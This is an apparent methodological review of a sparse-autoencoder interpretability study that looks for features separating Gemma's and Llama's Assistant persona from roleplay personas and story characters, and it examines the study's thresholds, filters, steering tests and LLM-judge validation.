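The user's emotion could be directed at the model, themselves or someone else. The personas were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. Each of the 42,500 samples also included 50 tokens of the model's reply.

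Danilov and colleagues used tokens to decide where to measure, as Galichin and colleagues had done with "wait", rather than to find detectors of particular words. They measured at the boundary between turns, which in Gemma's chat format has five tokens: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and another line break. These tokens come after the whole request and before the reply, so attention can already have gathered information about the speaker there. They also measured at every "you" in the user's message and every "I" in the reply.

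They used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with about 65,000 latents, which are available for layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. They left out layer 29 because few of the model's 34 layers come after it, and steering there had little effect in a preliminary test. These SAEs use JumpReLU, so the learned thresholds determined whether a feature was active at a position.

### The floors of 40% and 60%

At a boundary position, the scan kept a feature only if it was active in at least 40% of samples. This threshold must have applied within each setting, rather than across the whole dataset as the paper describes, because the scan kept features that are active only in stories, which make up just 12% of the samples.

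A feature that marks the Assistant should arguably be active in nearly every Assistant sample. Danilov and colleagues chose a lower floor because of feature splitting. If an SAE divides one feature evenly among C latents, each of them is active in about 1/C of the samples. They set C to 2.5, which gives

floor = 1 / 2.5 = 40%

Nobody had measured splitting in this SAE, so they based the value on other SAEs, where one feature corresponds to about 1.5 to 3 latents on average.

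For pronouns they raised the floor to 60%. A sample that contains "you" or "I" has about two of them, and the scan counted a feature as active if it responded to any one. If a feature is active on 40% of individual pronouns, its chance of being active on at least one of two is

1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 64%

which they rounded down. This assumes that the two activations are independent. If a feature is always active on both pronouns or on neither, it is still active in only 40% of samples, and the 60% floor removes it. The floor is also more lenient for "I", which occurs 2.35 times on average in samples that contain it. The same calculation would give about 70% for "I".

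### Entropy and rephrasing

The second filter removed features that were about equally common everywhere. It compared six categories, namely the Assistant, each of the four personas, and Story. For each feature, p(k) is its density in category k divided by the sum of its six densities, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p(k) · log p(k) / log 6

Like the H in ReasonScore, this H runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when a feature is active equally often in every category. The scan removed every feature with an H above 0.95, which can include features that are active much more often in the Assistant setting. For example, a feature that is active in every Assistant sample and in 40% of the samples in each other category has an H of 0.954. The filter also doesn't account for activation strength, so it would remove a feature that is active in every sample but ten times stronger in the Assistant setting.

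The third filter tested whether a feature depended on the exact wording of the prompt. All the roleplay prompts began with "You are", which might activate a feature unrelated to personas. The researchers replaced that phrase with "You're" or "Respond as" and kept only features that were still active in at least 40% of samples. For stories, they changed the instruction to "Tell a story" and, as a harder test, gave the model the opening of a story to continue with no instruction. They kept features that failed only the harder test but analysed them separately, as features for starting a story. These made up about 60% of the features exclusive to stories, so a scan without this test could easily have mistaken them for features of story characters.

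This filter did not cover the pronouns, because "you" and "I" occur at varying positions. Pronoun features in the final set may therefore still depend on the wording.

### The steering test and its judge

The researchers steered each remaining feature in both directions:

x′ = x + α · m(f) · d(f), with α = 2 or −2

Here m(f) is the feature's highest activation anywhere in the data, and d(f) is the direction it writes. They added this at every position. For each feature, they used 12 prompts, four per setting, and generated three replies to each prompt in each of two directions. This gave 72 texts per feature, in six groups of 12, one for each combination of setting and direction.

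A language model, Qwen 3.7 Max, compared the steered texts with unsteered ones, described the effect and marked the texts that showed it. A feature passed if at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two groups showed the effect. The researchers then read the model's output for every feature that passed and labeled the feature.

To check the judge, a person labelled 191 texts for 25 features without seeing the judge's verdicts. Against those labels, the judge had a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 98%. A second person agreed with the first on 93% of the texts. The labellers could read the judge's description of the effect, so the check shows that the judge applied its descriptions consistently, but is weaker evidence that someone else would have described the same effect.

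Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation because ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it seemed linked to. They attribute this to feature splitting and to the model reading the same information at several tokens. This is plausible, but it also means that the scan can show what a feature can cause but not whether the behaviour depends on it.

### What each layer would have shown alone

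Under 1% of the features that were active at the chosen positions made it through all the filters:

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active at the chosen positions | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| Left after all filters | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Make the text more literary | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Change its tone | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Bring in a subject, such as teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |
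| Bring out the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The remaining features mostly affect grammar or layout, or have no consistent effect. The number of final features grew most at the line break just before the reply, from 18 at layer 9 to 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22.

A researcher who scanned only layer 9 would have concluded that the Assistant is a complete speaker that can take over from any other. Steering four of layer 9's eight features made the model step out of its role and comment on the task, for example by describing how it would play the character. For three of the four, this worked even after the persona had replied, as long as the steering covered at least part of a user's turn. Steering three other features made personas behave or describe themselves like an AI. The eight features were about as active in stories as in ordinary Assistant replies, so the Assistant would have seemed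 present in stories too.

A scan of layer 17 alone would have suggested that the Assistant is a set of habits. Four of its five features made personas do things like comfort the user or offer help, without changing their identities. None of the five was active in stories.

In a scan of layer 22 alone, the Assistant would have seemed like a minor detail compared with tones and subjects, whose features are much more common at this layer. One of the layer's two Assistant features represents the fact that Gemma is a language model from Google, and the other makes characters mention that they have a task to process.

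Layer 9 also had two features that were rare in Assistant replies and common in roleplay and stories. One of them, number 4360, was active in 8% of Assistant samples, at least 91% of the samples for each persona, and every story a user had asked for. Steering both features down made the model write like the Assistant trying to play a character. Scanning only the other two layers would have missed these features.

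Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas keep a core of Assistant features that story characters lack. They found 30, 44 and 24 features shared by the Assistant and roleplay at the three layers, but only 1, 7 and 4 shared by the Assistant and stories. The entropy filter contributes to this contrast. It keeps a feature that is equally common in the Assistant and all four personas but absent from stories (H = 0.90), and removes one that is equally common in stories too (H = 1). The counts therefore exclude the features that the three settings have most in common. Better evidence for the conclusion is that features for the Assistant's habits were active in 57% of roleplay samples on average and in at most 2% of stories.

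### How far the result depends on the method

The scan covered only three of the model's 34 layers. It skipped the seven layers between 9 and 17 and the last third of the model. If features in Gemma 3 last about five layers, as they seem to in parts of Gemma 2 2B, some could appear and disappear within the skipped layers, and the scan would miss them. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs of other widths for every layer, so the scan could have included the layers in between, though not with the same latents.

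The 40% floor depends on a rough estimate of the number of latents per feature. With 1.5 latents per feature, the floor would be 67%, and with 3 it would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that latents divide a feature's samples evenly. If one latent covers 70% of the samples and another covers 30%, the scan keeps the first and loses the second. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that other thresholds could change the counts. Repeating the scan at floors of 33% and 67% would show whether the differences between layers remain.

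The test was easy to pass because the steering was strong, at twice the highest activation in the data. When the researchers steered with 50 random directions per layer at comparable strengths, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. Passing is therefore poor evidence that a feature does anything specific. The real features differed from the random directions in the kind of effect they had. Most of the random directions that passed had no consistent effect across the six groups, and none brought out the Assistant.

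That last comparison is weaker evidence for the later layers, because Assistant features are rare there. Only 2 of the 196 features at layer 22 bring out the Assistant. If random directions did so at the same rate, the chance of finding none among the 20 random directions that passed would still be about 81%. The chance is about 6% at layer 9 and below 3% for all three layers together. A stricter control would have steered with SAE features that the earlier filters had rejected.

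The falling pass rate also makes the layers harder to compare. Steering at layer 22 leaves fewer layers to turn a change into different text, so the same kind of feature might have a broad effect at layer 9 and a narrow one at layer 22. This may explain some of the apparent shift from a complete speaker to a single fact.

For some features, the researchers also measured the effect of weaker steering, at a quarter and half of a typical peak activation. They used the average difference between the model's vectors as a persona and as the Assistant as a scale. Steering downwards brought out the Assistant for six of the literary features at layer 9, three at layer 17 and two at layer 22. For nearly all of these, weak steering moved the residual stream along the scale in the expected direction. The separation was 1.0 to 3.7 times the spread among random SAE features, but taking each feature's figure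 from the layer where it did best inflates this range.

### The check on Llama

Danilov and colleagues repeated the scan on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from a different team. Their selection left 274 features at layer 7, 314 at layer 15 and 417 at layer 23. Nine of these brought out the Assistant's habits or its nature as an AI. They were active in 74% of Assistant samples on average, 56% of roleplay samples and at most 0.1% of stories. The Assistant and roleplay again shared far more features than the Assistant and stories did.

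The main conclusion therefore isn't limited to Gemma or its SAEs. However, the second scan used the same passages, floors, entropy limit and judge, so it doesn't test whether the conclusion depends on those choices.

The layers where the features appeared matched less well between the two models. Gemma had the most Assistant features at the earliest layer scanned, while Llama had two at layer 7, five at layer 15 and two at layer 23. Half of the Assistant features at Gemma's layer 9 were of the kind that makes the model step out of its role, but none of Llama's nine were. The Llama feature that most clearly separated the Assistant from personas and story characters was at layer 15, almost halfway through the model, whereas Gemma's clearest features were about a quarter of the way through. Scanning only one early layer in Llama, chosen from the Gemma results, would have missed that Llama feature.
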